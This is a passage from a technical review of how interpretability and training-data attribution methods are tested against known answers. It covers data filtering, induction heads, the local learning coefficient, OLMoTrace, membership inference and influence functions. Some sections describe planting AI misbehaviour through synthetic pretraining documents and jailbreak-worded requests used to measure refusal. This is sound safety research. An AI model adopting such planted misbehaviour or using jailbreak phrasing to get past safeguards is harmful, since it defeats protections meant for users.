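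The filtered models did no better than chance on a version of a biology test in which they rated each answer without seeing the alternatives. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated knowledge. They released the models partly so that others could study how removing data affects a model's mechanisms. In such studies, the documented cause is the blocklist, which covers more than the topic it was meant to filter out, so a method that reported weaker knowledge of ordinary microbiology might well be correct.

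Removing examples of a skill doesn't guarantee that the skill is absent. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained a chess model on complete games but gave it no training signal for predicting replies to check. It put about half of its probability on moves that ignored the check, compared with 2% for a normally trained model. Yet when there were several legal replies, the legal reply it rated highest was the move actually played 64% of the time, compared with 68% for the normal model and 30% by chance. The model had learned a lot about good replies from other positions, but not that it had to respond to the check. A tester who assumed that it knew nothing about replying to check would mark a correct finding as a false positive.

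*Under the Influence* (2026) tested influence functions, an attribution method, and found that filtering out training examples that support facts had a much smaller effect than filtering out examples of linguistic patterns. The size of an effect can also depend on the seed. Marosi and Antal trained 7-billion-parameter models with only 30% of the training signal for countries' capitals. The loss of skill differed between two seeds by 0.31 logits (a measure of log odds), more than twice the error of the researchers' predictions within each seed.

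*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) removed and added text about AI to test whether training on accounts of badly behaved AI makes a model behave badly. The first model was the unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model with an added mid-training stage. For the second, the researchers filtered out most discussion of AI. Two more were trained on the unfiltered data plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. One model's documents showed AI systems choosing harmful actions, and the other's showed them choosing acceptable ones. The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it scenarios with two options. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful one.

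| Pretraining data | Questions based on articles | Questions based on textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The last two rows come close to planting. For each of the article questions, Tice and colleagues had language models write almost 3,000 documents in which AI systems in similar situations all make the same choice, much like the invented documents researchers use to build planted models. They wrote no documents for the textbook questions, so the fall from 40% to 6% shows that the good behaviour spread to new situations. For the filtered model, the researchers only chose what to remove and measured the results, so nobody wrote the behaviour behind the 31% or the 22% into the data.

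The pronoun experiment falls between these cases. People wrote the text and the researchers did not write any example answers, but they systematically altered the text to change a particular kind of bias. If researchers could have written down the expected behaviour before training, the model has the main advantage of a planted one, which is that there is a specific answer to look for. It may also have the main disadvantage, which is that the behaviour is easier to find than one from ordinary training. The models given synthetic documents may avoid the traces that narrow fine-tuning leaves, because 99% of their pretraining text was ordinary. Tice and colleagues suggest using these models to study model diffing, but did not test any diffing methods on them.

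Writing a behaviour into pretraining data doesn't guarantee that the model will learn it, either. The documents about misbehaving AI had no effect on answers to the textbook questions. After identical post-training, the model trained on them chose the harmful option less often than the unfiltered model. O'Brien and colleagues added documents with false biology to try to suppress the real knowledge further, but training on them often raised the filtered models' test scores.

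Tice and colleagues used about 20,000 GPU-hours to pretrain each model and didn't have enough compute for a second seed. Their error bars show variation across eight wordings of the prompt, not across seeds. They cite PolyPythias and the work on word probabilities as evidence that training is surprisingly stable across seeds. But those results are about benchmark accuracy, internal representations and the prediction of ordinary text, and don't show how much a model's choices in ethical scenarios vary.

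### 150 safety-trained models

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured how refusal of harmful requests varies with the seed. They produced 150 models by giving all 75 of DataDecide's 1-billion-parameter models (25 recipes with three pretraining seeds each) the same safety post-training twice, with the examples in a different order each time. Each model gave 20 answers to each of 3,212 harmful requests worded to get past its safety training. An automated judge decided which answers were refusals. The non-refusal rate for a request is the share of answers that were not refusals.

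To find out whether two models fail on the same requests, the researchers calculated the Pearson correlation between their rates:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})(b_i - \bar{b})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})^2 \, \sum_i (b_i - \bar{b})^2}}$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the two models' non-refusal rates on request $i$, and $\bar{a}$ and $\bar{b}$ are their averages over all requests. The correlation is 1 if the two sets of rates rise and fall together in exact proportion, and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

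Twenty answers give only a rough estimate of a rate. If a model complies with a request half of the time, the measured rate will typically be off by about 11 points in either direction. This noise would keep even two identical models from correlating at 1. Chang and colleagues estimated its size by comparing each model with itself. They correlated the rates from its odd-numbered answers with those from its even-numbered ones, then used a standard formula to convert the result from 10 answers to 20. This gives a reliability, $\rho$, for each model. Dividing by the reliabilities corrects the correlation between two models:

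$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{\rho_a \rho_b}}$$

For example, if the two halves correlate at 0.90 in both models, the reliability for 20 answers is about 0.95. A measured correlation of 0.80 between the models then becomes about 0.84.

| What the two models share | Average corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same data recipe, with different pretraining seeds | 0.811 |
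| Neither the data recipe nor the pretraining run | 0.779 |

Most of the drop in correlation comes from using a different pretraining run, and changing the data as well lowers it only a little further. The order was the same in all 25 recipes. An automated judge might exaggerate the agreement between near-identical models by making the same mistakes on both, so two of the researchers labelled 1,200 answers from four models by hand. Models from the same pretraining run still agreed more, though by a somewhat smaller margin than with the judge's labels.

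Repeating a pretraining run with the same seed does not reproduce the same model. Chang and colleagues repeated one run twice on their own hardware, using the original seed, code and data. Models built on the original and the reruns had an average correlation of only 0.844, much closer to the correlation for models built on runs with different seeds than for models built on the same run. Rounding differences evidently grew during training. The term "seed variation" is therefore slightly misleading, since much of the variation remains when the seed is fixed.

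The data recipe matters much more for how often a model complies overall. Correlation doesn't measure this overall rate. If one model complies with three requests 10%, 50% and 90% of the time, and another complies 5%, 45% and 85% of the time, their correlation is 1, even though the second is safer on every request. Chang and colleagues therefore split the variance in average non-refusal rate across the 150 models into three parts. The data recipe accounted for 49%, the pretraining run within a recipe for 32%, and the order of the post-training examples for 19%. These estimates are rough, with a 95% interval of 12% to 70% for the recipe's share.

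So the data do affect the overall rate, but one model per recipe measures the effect poorly. Comparing two recipes using a single model from each gave the opposite order from the full set of models in 23.4% of cases. A single model's average was typically 3.44 points away from the average for its recipe, about as far as the recipes were from one another. With three pretraining runs per recipe, the error fell to 1.99 points.

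### How large a difference must be

A difference between two single runs therefore counts as a data effect only if it is larger than seed variation would produce for that measure. If repeated runs on the same data have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the difference between two such runs has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$. A common convention is to require twice that:

$$|y_A - y_B| > 2\sqrt{2}\,\sigma \approx 2.8\,\sigma$$

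Here $y_A$ and $y_B$ are the scores of the two runs. The table applies this to the measures above.

| Measure | Standard deviation between runs | Difference needed between two single runs |
|---|---|---|
| StereoSet bias, 410-million-parameter Pythia | 0.84 points | 2.4 points |
| CrowS-Pairs bias, 410-million-parameter Pythia | 1.21 points | 3.4 points |
| Benchmark accuracy, 1-billion-parameter DataDecide | up to 2 points | up to 5.7 points |
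| Average non-refusal rate, safety-trained DataDecide | 3.44 points | 9.7 points |

Few of the recipe effects on bias would exceed the threshold. The largest change in an overall score that Yahia and colleagues highlight is a 3.70-point rise on CrowS-Pairs after quality filtering, which is just above the threshold. The same kind of filter, applied to another corpus, lowered the score by 1.85 points. With dozens of comparisons, one or two should exceed the threshold by chance. The thresholds for bias are also only a guide, because they come from smaller models trained on different data.

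Nobody has measured $\sigma$, the standard deviation between seeds, for the models that Tice and colleagues trained, but we can use the rule to calculate how small $\sigma$ must be for each difference to pass. On the article questions, the 36-point fall from adding documents about well-behaved AI would pass if $\sigma$ were below about 13 points, which seems likely. The 14-point fall from filtering would pass only if $\sigma$ were below about 5 points. The 6-point rise from adding documents about misbehaving AI would pass only if $\sigma$ were below about 2 points, so it is weak evidence of an effect.

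Researchers can lower the threshold by averaging several runs for each dataset, or by branching late from a shared checkpoint, as in the pronoun experiment. Branching removes only the variation from training before the checkpoint, and the order of the post-training examples alone accounted for 19% of the variance in non-refusal rates.

Someone testing a diffing method on DataDecide can first run it on two models trained on the same data recipe with different seeds. Any differences it finds may be real, but the data recipe did not cause them. If the method then finds much the same differences between models trained on Dolma 1.7 with and without Reddit, the tester has no reason to attribute them to Reddit.

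## Induction heads as a known event in training

Researchers have a good idea of what changes between two checkpoints of the same run during one early stretch of pretraining. In this stretch, language models quite suddenly become much better at continuing text that repeats something from earlier in the passage. Most of the evidence points to a mechanism called an induction head as the cause.

### How an induction head works

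Suppose a story mentions "Mrs Dursley" and the word "Mrs" appears again some sentences later. If we call "Mrs" A and "Dursley" B, the text so far is A B ... A, and an induction head makes the model more likely to predict B. This works for any two tokens, even a pair that never occurred together in the training data, because the pair comes from the passage.

Language models move information between tokens with attention heads. At each token, a head divides a fixed amount of attention among that token and the ones before it, and copies information from the tokens it attends to. The induction rule needs two heads in different layers. In a text that contains "Mrs Dursley" and later "Mrs" again, a previous-token head in the earlier layer copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of "Dursley" also records that "Mrs" came before it. At the second "Mrs", an induction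 head in the later layer finds that record, attends to "Dursley", and raises the probability of "Dursley" as the next token. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) explains that one layer is not enough because "Dursley" and the second "Mrs" initially have no information in common for a head to match.

To measure how strongly a head does this, researchers give the model a sequence of random tokens and then the same sequence again. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, use 50 random tokens and define the induction score of a head as

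$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{50} a(r'_i \to r_{i+1})$$

Here $r'_i$ is the second occurrence of the $i$-th token, and $a(r'_i \to r_{i+1})$ is the head's attention from there to the token that followed the first occurrence. The score is averaged over 1,000 sequences and scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Because the tokens are random, memorised phrases can't raise the score.

### The jump between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens

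Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 models through training. They measured in-context learning, or how much a model benefits from earlier text, by comparing its loss on the 50th and 500th tokens of a passage. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token, so lower is better. Until about 2.5 billion tokens of training, loss was less than 0.15 lower at the 500th token than at the 50th. By 5 billion tokens the gap was about 0.4, and it stayed there for the rest of training. A gap of 0.4 means the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th token as at the 50th ($e^{0.4} \approx 1.5$).

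Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve showed a small bump. One-layer models, which cannot form the circuit, showed none of these changes. The window did not match any scheduled change in the learning rate or other training settings.

Timing alone doesn't show that the heads caused the improvement, so Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture to make the circuit easier to form. A head decides where to attend by comparing the current token with a vector for each available position, called its key. In the changed models, each key was a mixture of the usual key and the one before it:

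$$k_j^{\text{new}} = s\,k_j + (1-s)\,k_{j-1}$$

The model learns a value of $s$ between 0 and 1 for each head. The key for "Dursley" can then include "Mrs" without a previous-token head. With this change, one-layer models acquired the in-context learning they had lacked, and deeper models acquired it earlier. Removing induction heads from small, trained attention-only models removed almost all of their in-context learning. For large models, the evidence is mainly correlational, and some of it rests on only 15 training checkpoints.

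### Dating the event in Pythia

Induction heads make a useful test because nobody planted them, they form in a fairly narrow window, and a tester can confirm their presence with a score that doesn't depend on the method being tested. A method meant to detect stages of development should detect a change in that window without being set up to look for repeated text. Olsson and colleagues' altered models could serve as further tests, since the method should detect the change earlier in a two-layer model with mixed keys and not at all in an ordinary one-layer model.

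Different studies roughly agree on when induction heads emerge. Yin and Steinhardt saw them emerge in Pythia around step 1,000, or after about 2.1 billion tokens at 2,097,152 tokens per step. Olsson and colleagues' window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens would correspond to steps 1,192 to 2,384. Yin and Steinhardt examined only eight intermediate checkpoints, so a gap of a few hundred steps is weak evidence of a real difference. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and Yu, 2024) found that abilities and the components behind them emerged after similar numbers of tokens in models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

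But the timing depends on how the model is trained. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) varied the batch size, the length of the passages and the amount of repetition in the data. Each run lasted only a billion tokens, so any induction heads formed before the window Olsson and colleagues reported. None formed with passages of 16 tokens or fewer, or when only 30% of passages contained a naturally repeated pair of tokens. In a much simplified model, Muşat and colleagues proved that the time until an induction head emerges grows with the square of the passage length. A tester should therefore measure the induction score in the run being studied instead of relying on published timing.

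### The local learning coefficient

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, came close to the unprompted test. They tracked the local learning coefficient (LLC), which describes how freely a model's weights can vary before its loss rises. For weights $w^*$ at a minimum of the loss, let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is at most $\epsilon$ higher. As $\epsilon$ approaches zero, this volume shrinks as

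$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\left(\log \tfrac{1}{\epsilon}\right)^{m-1}$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the LLC, and $c$ and $m$ are constants. Suppose a model has two weights. If the loss is $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, the low-loss region is a disc with area $\pi\epsilon$, so $\lambda = 1$. If the loss is $w_1^2$ and the other weight has no effect, the region is a strip of width $2\sqrt{\epsilon}$, so $\lambda = 1/2$. Making $\epsilon$ a hundred times smaller shrinks the disc to a hundredth of its area but the strip only to a tenth. A lower LLC means that more changes to the weights keep the loss low, and researchers also take it as a sign of a simpler model.

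Measuring the volume directly is impractical for a real model, so the researchers estimate the LLC by sampling. Starting from a checkpoint, they move the weights in small random steps that favour low loss, with a pull back towards the checkpoint. They then calculate how much higher the loss is on average than at the checkpoint:

$$\hat{\lambda} = n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}[\ell_n(w)] - \ell_n(w^*)\right)$$

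Here $\ell_n$ is the loss on $n$ training samples and $\beta$ sets how strongly the steps are biased towards low loss. If many nearby weights have low loss, the average rise in loss is small, and so is the estimate. The LLC is strictly defined only at a minimum, which a half-trained model has not reached, but Hoogland and colleagues found that the estimates were stable throughout training when the pull was strong enough.

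The researchers trained a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters and plotted its local learning coefficient (LLC) over training. They placed a boundary wherever the curve briefly levelled off, which divided training into five stages. They looked for what had changed in each stage only after setting these boundaries.

| Training steps | What the researchers found |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | The model learns which token tends to follow the current one |
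| 900 to 6,500 | It learns common phrases of three or four tokens and starts using word position |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Previous-token heads form |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads form and in-context learning improves |
| After 17,000 | No significant change |

The researchers set the stage boundaries without using any measure of induction, so the positions of those boundaries are good evidence that the LLC can detect when the event happens. That the event falls within a stage is not evidence, because the stages cover the whole run. Similar boundaries appeared with other random seeds. The LLC doesn't identify what changed, so the researchers determined that using existing scores for the heads they expected to find. They had chosen this architecture partly because earlier work had found induction heads in it.

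The circuit formed across two stages, so a tester would also have to decide beforehand whether one boundary or two counts as correct. The last stage could be a false positive or a real change that nobody has identified, and a tester can't tell which from the known event.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, point out that researchers have mostly matched changes in the LLC to known events after training, and that nobody has yet used it to predict a transition. They also describe a refinement that estimates the LLC for one attention head at a time. In a small two-layer model, researchers used it to find a previously undocumented circuit for common groups of tokens that need not be adjacent. This is stronger evidence for the LLC than another detection of induction heads, because the researchers had no existing score for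 that circuit to guide them.

### Influence that changes during training

Influence functions estimate how giving one training example more weight would change a model's loss on another example. They usually give a single answer for the finished model. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, instead estimated influence at successive checkpoints, using the same kind of sampling around each checkpoint as for the LLC:

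$$\text{influence}(i, j) = -\text{Cov}\left(\ell_i(w), \ell_j(w)\right)$$

If the losses on examples $i$ and $j$ rise and fall together as the weights vary, the covariance is positive and the influence is negative, which means training on one example helps with the other. The theory predicts that influence can peak during a sudden transition. The nearby weights then include versions of the model with and without the new ability, so the losses on all the examples that need it move together.

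A training example's influence can also change sign during training. Lee and colleagues trained a small network on the features of animals and plants. Training on "dog" helped the network learn "sparrow" while it was learning to separate animals from plants, but interfered once it was learning to separate mammals from birds. The researchers could check their influence estimates against a right answer by retraining without "dog", which gave a similar pattern.

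They then applied the method to Pythia's public checkpoints. Influence between tokens in repeated patterns began to strengthen at about step 128 and peaked near step 30,000, but the checkpoints were too far apart to follow the transition. Checkpoints in this part of training are 1,000 steps apart, so only the one at step 2,000 falls within the window of steps 1,192 to 2,384. The public checkpoints can therefore place the event to within about 1,000 steps, but showing that a method finds a sharp peak requires more checkpoints.

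Lee and colleagues retrained the 14-million-parameter Pythia model from scratch and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps for the first 20,000 steps, or every 210 million tokens instead of every 2.1 billion. The data order and hardware were different, so these checkpoints can't be treated as intermediate checkpoints of the original run. The researchers tested the model on random sequences whose second half repeated the first. Influence between the repeated halves of different sequences rose sharply and peaked as induction heads formed, while influence involving the unrepeated halves stayed low. The induction score began to rise slightly before this influence did, so the method confirmed the event but gave no advance warning of it. The test was also prompted, because the researchers had built the sequences to reveal induction.

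They next tested whether the timing of influence matters for learning. They trained a 3-million-parameter model several times from the same starting weights and with the same data order. In each run, they quadrupled the weight of tokens in repeated patterns during a different 500-step window. Without the extra weight, induction heads formed at about step 7,000. Extra weight between steps 4,000 and 5,500 made them form as early as step 5,000. Extra weight near the start of training delayed the heads or prevented stable ones from forming, which an influence score for the finished model could not have predicted.

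### Tracing the heads to training examples

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, asked which training examples build an induction head. They first find the head with its induction score, then estimate each example's influence on that head alone:

$$I(z) = -\nabla L(z)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla f$$

The gradient $\nabla L(z)$ describes how training on example $z$ would change the head's weights, and $\nabla f$ describes how changes to those weights affect $f$, a measure of how well the head performs its function. The matrix $H$ corrects for the curvature of the loss. All three are computed only over the chosen head's weights. Scoring the whole training set would take too much compute, so Chen and colleagues scored every example in a window around the heads' emergence.

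The researchers checked the results by counterfactual retraining on four Pythia models with 14 million to 160 million parameters. Because Pythia's data order is published, they could change selected examples and keep the rest of the sequence. When they blocked learning from the most influential examples, at most 10% of the total, the heads formed later or more weakly. Duplicating those examples made the heads form sooner. Doing the same with randomly chosen examples had little effect.

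Many of the top examples were highly repetitive, such as XML, LaTeX, database rows and strings like "AczgAczgAczg". This makes sense for a mechanism that continues repeated text, but it also makes the test easier. An attribution method scored on this event should have to beat both random selection and a simple search for repetitive documents.

The influential examples were spread evenly over training rather than concentrated just before the transition, and examples from earlier or later periods worked as replacements for those in the window. The heads kept developing even when the researchers blocked learning from 95% of the examples in that window. They also ended up about equally strong whether the influential examples were removed or duplicated. Chen and colleagues conclude that the heads form through steady accumulation and that repetitive examples mainly affect how quickly this happens.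 An answer key listing the documents that caused induction heads would therefore be misleading, although a method can still correctly identify which documents speed up their formation.

Changing the influential examples also changed in-context learning in the same direction. Chen and colleagues present this as causal evidence that induction heads drive in-context learning, but accept that there may be hidden confounders. For instance, repetitive text could also improve the model's use of context in other ways.

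### Limits of a single event

All of these researchers knew about induction heads before they began. They chose models, test sequences or scores that suited the event, and could adjust their methods until they detected it. Finding this one known event, like finding a single planted behaviour, gives little indication of how many other changes a method would miss.

Other changes happen in the same window. Barez and colleagues cite work in which attention heads with other functions formed at about the same time as induction heads, just as the model's predictions best matched human reading times. Olsson and colleagues suggest that models may be learning a more general skill, combining information across layers, and that induction heads are only one result. A method that reports a change at step 1,500 might be detecting any of these.

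Whether induction heads seem to form suddenly depends on what the tester measures. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained small models to match images with labels and held parts of the models' activations fixed during training. They identified three parts of the circuit that each developed smoothly but together may have produced a sudden fall in loss. A method that tracks individual components could therefore correctly show gradual change.

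Later changes in the same models are harder to date. A function-vector head carries a representation of a task the model has picked up from examples in its prompt, such as giving the opposite of a word. Yin and Steinhardt find these heads by scrambling the answers in the examples, inserting a head's average output from intact prompts, and measuring how much this helps the model answer correctly. In Pythia, function-vector heads appear at around step 16,000, or 34 billion tokens, and strengthen gradually until the end of training. Many of them start out as induction heads, so a label that is correct for a head at one checkpoint can be wrong at a later one.

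Function-vector heads also matter more for learning a task from examples. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing them substantially lowered accuracy on such tasks, while removing induction heads but keeping the strongest function-vector heads lowered it about as little as removing random heads. By Olsson and colleagues' measure, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, induction heads mattered more in all but the smallest models. A benchmark built on that measure would therefore date in-context learning to the early jump, although accuracy on tasks learned from examples keeps improving throughout training. A method that looks for sharp transitions could find induction heads every time and still miss the slower growth of function-vector heads, which has no single step that a tester could mark as correct.

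## Testing data attribution against searchable training corpora

The formation of induction heads gives a tester one known event. A released training corpus can supply many more right answers, because anyone can search it. How much a search settles depends on which of three questions the tester is asking:

- Membership: was this particular text in the training data?
- Containment: do the training data contain the fact or phrase that the model produced?
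- Cause: did that text lead the model to produce it?

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) includes an example in which an OLMo model states that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, and a search retrieves ten training documents with exactly the same words. If a tester deleted one of these documents and trained the model again, at least nine others would remain, along with any pages that give the date in different words. The new model would almost certainly still give the date, so the deleted document can't be called the cause of the answer.

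A text can also influence an answer without containing it. As Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, a model could infer that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii from a sentence saying he was born in Honolulu. Even an exact quotation doesn't prove that the model was trained on the text. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) reports verbatim completions of texts that share no run of n tokens with the training data.

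### Finding exact matches with OLMoTrace

The training data of OLMo 2 32B Instruct contain 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. Scanning them for every answer would take too long, so Liu and colleagues index them in advance with a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus in dictionary order of the text that begins there. All occurrences of "built for the 1962" are therefore next to each other in the list.

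For each position in the model's answer, OLMoTrace looks up the rest of the answer from that point on. The corpus almost never contains all of that text, but the lookup shows where it would fall in the sorted list. One of the two entries on either side of that place must share the longest opening with it, so a single lookup finds the longest match that starts at that position in the answer. The tool runs these lookups in parallel and then drops any match that lies inside a longer one. Matches must consist of whole words and can't continue past the end of a sentence.

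Most matches are ordinary phrases. To find the more distinctive ones, the tool multiplies the corpus frequencies of the tokens in each match and keeps the matches with the smallest products, which tend to be long or to contain rare words. It keeps about one match for every 20 tokens of the answer and fetches up to ten documents for each match. It ranks the documents with BM25, a standard keyword-search formula that scores a document by the words it shares with the query, giving more weight to rarer words.

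On 98 conversations with answers averaging 458 tokens, the search took an average of 4.46 seconds and used no GPUs. A human expert rated the documents' relevance from 0 to 3, and the average was 1.90 for the top document and 1.43 for the top five. Tuning the settings with GPT-4o as a judge raised GPT-4o's average rating from 1.73 to 1.82 for the top document and from 1.28 to 1.50 for the top five.

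These ratings measure whether a document is on the same topic, and Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents as causes of the model's output. For example, when OLMo solved a competition problem in combinatorics, the tool found one step of its solution, the calculation that 10 choose 4 is 210, in the post-training data. The match doesn't show whether the model remembered the step or worked it out.

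Some matches don't point to any particular source. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes giving a small OLMo 2 model the first 25 tokens of documents it had trained on. The model reproduced the next 25 tokens exactly for many of them, especially licences and other boilerplate, which usually exist in many copies.

OLMoTrace is most useful to testers for checking claims about exact wording. A search that finds no match refutes an attribution method's finding that a model copied a sentence, but not a finding that the model learned the same fact from a paraphrase.

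### Detecting membership without the data

Outsiders can't search the training corpus of a closed model, so researchers have developed methods that infer from the model's outputs whether a text was in it. Most of them look for text to which the model gives unusually high probability. Testing these methods requires texts already known to be in the corpus or absent from it. Some benchmarks treat texts published before the model's training cutoff as included and later texts as absent, which lets a method score well just by detecting how old a text is.

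*WildTrace* (Zhang, Liu and Wei, 2026) avoided this problem by rerunning OLMo 3's post-training on the 7-billion-parameter base model. It used 2.15 million examples for SFT, 260,000 preference pairs for DPO and 170,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. At each stage, it held out 250 examples from each of four kinds of task and compared them with 250 examples of the same kind that the model trained on. Classifiers that saw only the text could barely tell the two groups apart, so age and style revealed little about which examples the model had trained on.

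The researchers score detection by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen member gets a higher membership score than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5. The best of the 13 methods in the main comparison, Min-K%++, uses the tokens that were hardest for the model to predict and averaged only 0.558.

| Task | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
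| Maths | 0.602 | 0.504 | 0.545 |
| Coding | 0.615 | 0.543 | 0.462 |
| Instruction following | 0.646 | 0.473 | 0.508 |
| General questions | 0.758 | 0.544 | 0.491 |

With 250 texts in each group, chance alone would usually put the AUC between about 0.45 and 0.55. All the DPO and reinforcement learning results fall in this range, so they give no evidence that the method works for those training methods. Zhang and colleagues suggest that SFT leaves a stronger signal because it trains the model to reproduce each response directly.

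Two further experiments show why earlier results looked better. In the first, a simple method based on the entropy of the model's predictions had an AUC of 0.927 when the model was trained on only 20,000 SFT examples, but 0.517 when it was trained on a million. In the second, a perplexity-based method separated general questions from maths problems with an AUC of 0.949. The model had trained on neither set, so the method was detecting the subject matter.

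Membership in WildTrace is certain only for the exact examples and only for the post-training stage. The remaining training data could include a close variant of a held-out problem, and OLMo 3's mid-training mix already contains instruction data. A method that flags such a problem as training data would be wrong about membership but might be right that the model had learned the material.

Longer texts may be easier to detect, because weak evidence from many passages can add up. In *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, Niu, Ge and Huang (2026) combine evidence across a document and then across a collection, using texts known to be outside the training data to control the rate of false positives. One of their tests uses Pythia, whose training corpus, the Pile, has an official held-out portion. It compares 79,046 scientific papers from the training portion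 with 4,841 from the held-out portion. Their test on books relies on publication dates, treating 105 books from 2021 or earlier as training data and 60 from 2023 as outside it. A good score on the books would be weaker evidence, because a method could separate the two groups by date rather than by whether they were in the training data, a problem that WildTrace was built to avoid.

### Influence functions

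Neither a search nor a membership test addresses cause. Influence functions, which also served to trace induction heads to training examples, estimate it without retraining. For a whole model, the influence of an example $z$ on the loss for a query $q$, such as a question with its answer, is

$$I(z, q) = -\nabla L(q)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

As in the formula for induction heads, $\nabla L(z)$ describes how training on $z$ would change the weights, and $\nabla L(q)$ does the same for the query. If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on $z$ also lowers the loss on $q$. The influence is then negative, so $z$ supports the answer.

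The Hessian matrix $H$ again corrects for the curvature of the loss. Where the curvature is high, moving the weights quickly raises the loss on the other examples, so $z$ can move them only a little. Suppose a model has two weights, both gradients are (2, 2), and the curvature is 4 for one weight and 1 for the other. The influence is $-(4/4 + 4/1) = -5$, and the weight with the lower curvature contributes four fifths of it.

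The derivation assumes that the loss is convex and that training has reached its minimum, and neither holds for a language model. The Hessian of a model with 8 billion parameters would also have 64 billion billion entries. Researchers therefore approximate it. EK-FAC estimates the curvature in a simplified form, layer by layer. TRAK compresses each gradient with a random projection and estimates the curvature from the compressed gradients. TracIn leaves out the Hessian altogether and adds up the products of the two gradients at several checkpoints:

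$$\text{TracIn}(z, q) = \sum_k \nabla L(q; \theta_k)^{\top}\, \nabla L(z; \theta_k)$$

Here $\theta_k$ are the weights at checkpoint $k$, and a positive score means that $z$ supports the answer.

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, applied such a method, TrackStar, to an 8-billion-parameter model and its entire corpus of 160 billion tokens. TrackStar computes a gradient for each of the corpus's 365 million passages and divides every component by its typical size during training. It then compresses the gradient to 65,536 numbers and applies a curvature correction, which also gives less weight to whatever the test questions have in common. Finally, it scales every gradient to the same length, because long, irrelevant passages with large gradients otherwise tend to rank highest. The stored gradients took up 87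 terabytes.

### Texts that state a fact and texts that influence it

Fact tracing means finding the training examples that taught a model a fact. Akyürek and colleagues built the first quantitative benchmark for it, FTRACE. They selected facts that a pretrained model did not know, then trained the model on Wikipedia sentences stating them, so those sentences were the correct answers for the benchmark. BM25, which does not use the model, ranked the sentences better than both TracIn and a comparison of the model's internal representations.

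The benchmark favours keyword search because its questions share words with the sentences that answer them, and because the model may have partly known some facts already, which leaves little for gradient methods to detect. When the researchers invented the facts and varied the wording, the gradient methods were much more competitive.

Chang and colleagues measured containment and influence separately, using 5,415 factual questions. Their containment measure, mean reciprocal rank, depends on how high a method ranks the first passage that states the fact. It is 1 if that passage always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. To measure influence, they trained the finished model for one more step on a retrieved passage and recorded how much the probability of the right answer rose. They averaged this increase over each method's top ten passages.

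| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Rise in probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 0.83 points |
| Gecko, a text-embedding model | 0.636 | 0.54 points |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 2.11 points |

BM25 was about twice as good as TrackStar at finding passages that state the fact, but TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the right answer more than twice as much as BM25's. In a smaller test on Wikipedia sentences, those TrackStar chose raised the probability by 0.90 points, compared with 0.52 for sentences annotated as stating the fact. Using the annotated sentences as the answer key would have penalised TrackStar for finding more influential ones.

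Many of the passages TrackStar retrieves support an answer indirectly. The model correctly completed a sentence saying that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, and the top passage was about a different man named Alemayehu. The model may have guessed the city from the name. Other passages look like noise. The top one for the founding of Cadillac in Detroit advertises a comics podcast. The passages can also expose errors in the answer key. The key places Victoria Park in Australia and marks "United Kingdom" wrong, but TrackStar retrieved a page about a Victoria Park in London.

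The influence measure favours gradient methods because a product of gradients estimates the effect of one more training step. The measure also doesn't show what would have happened without the passage. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) raises this concern about ground truth based on further training, which may reflect the extra steps themselves, especially if the model has not converged.

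*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, instead removed the highest-ranked examples and retrained the model. The table compares BM25 with LESS, a gradient method, on facts from FTRACE. The middle columns show how many of the supporting sentences each method ranked in its top 50. The last two show how often the model still stated the facts when retrained without the method's top ten examples, so lower is better.

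| Model | Found by BM25 | Found by LESS | Still stated after BM25 removal | Still stated after LESS removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 78.0% | 17.4% | 49.3% | 36.7% |
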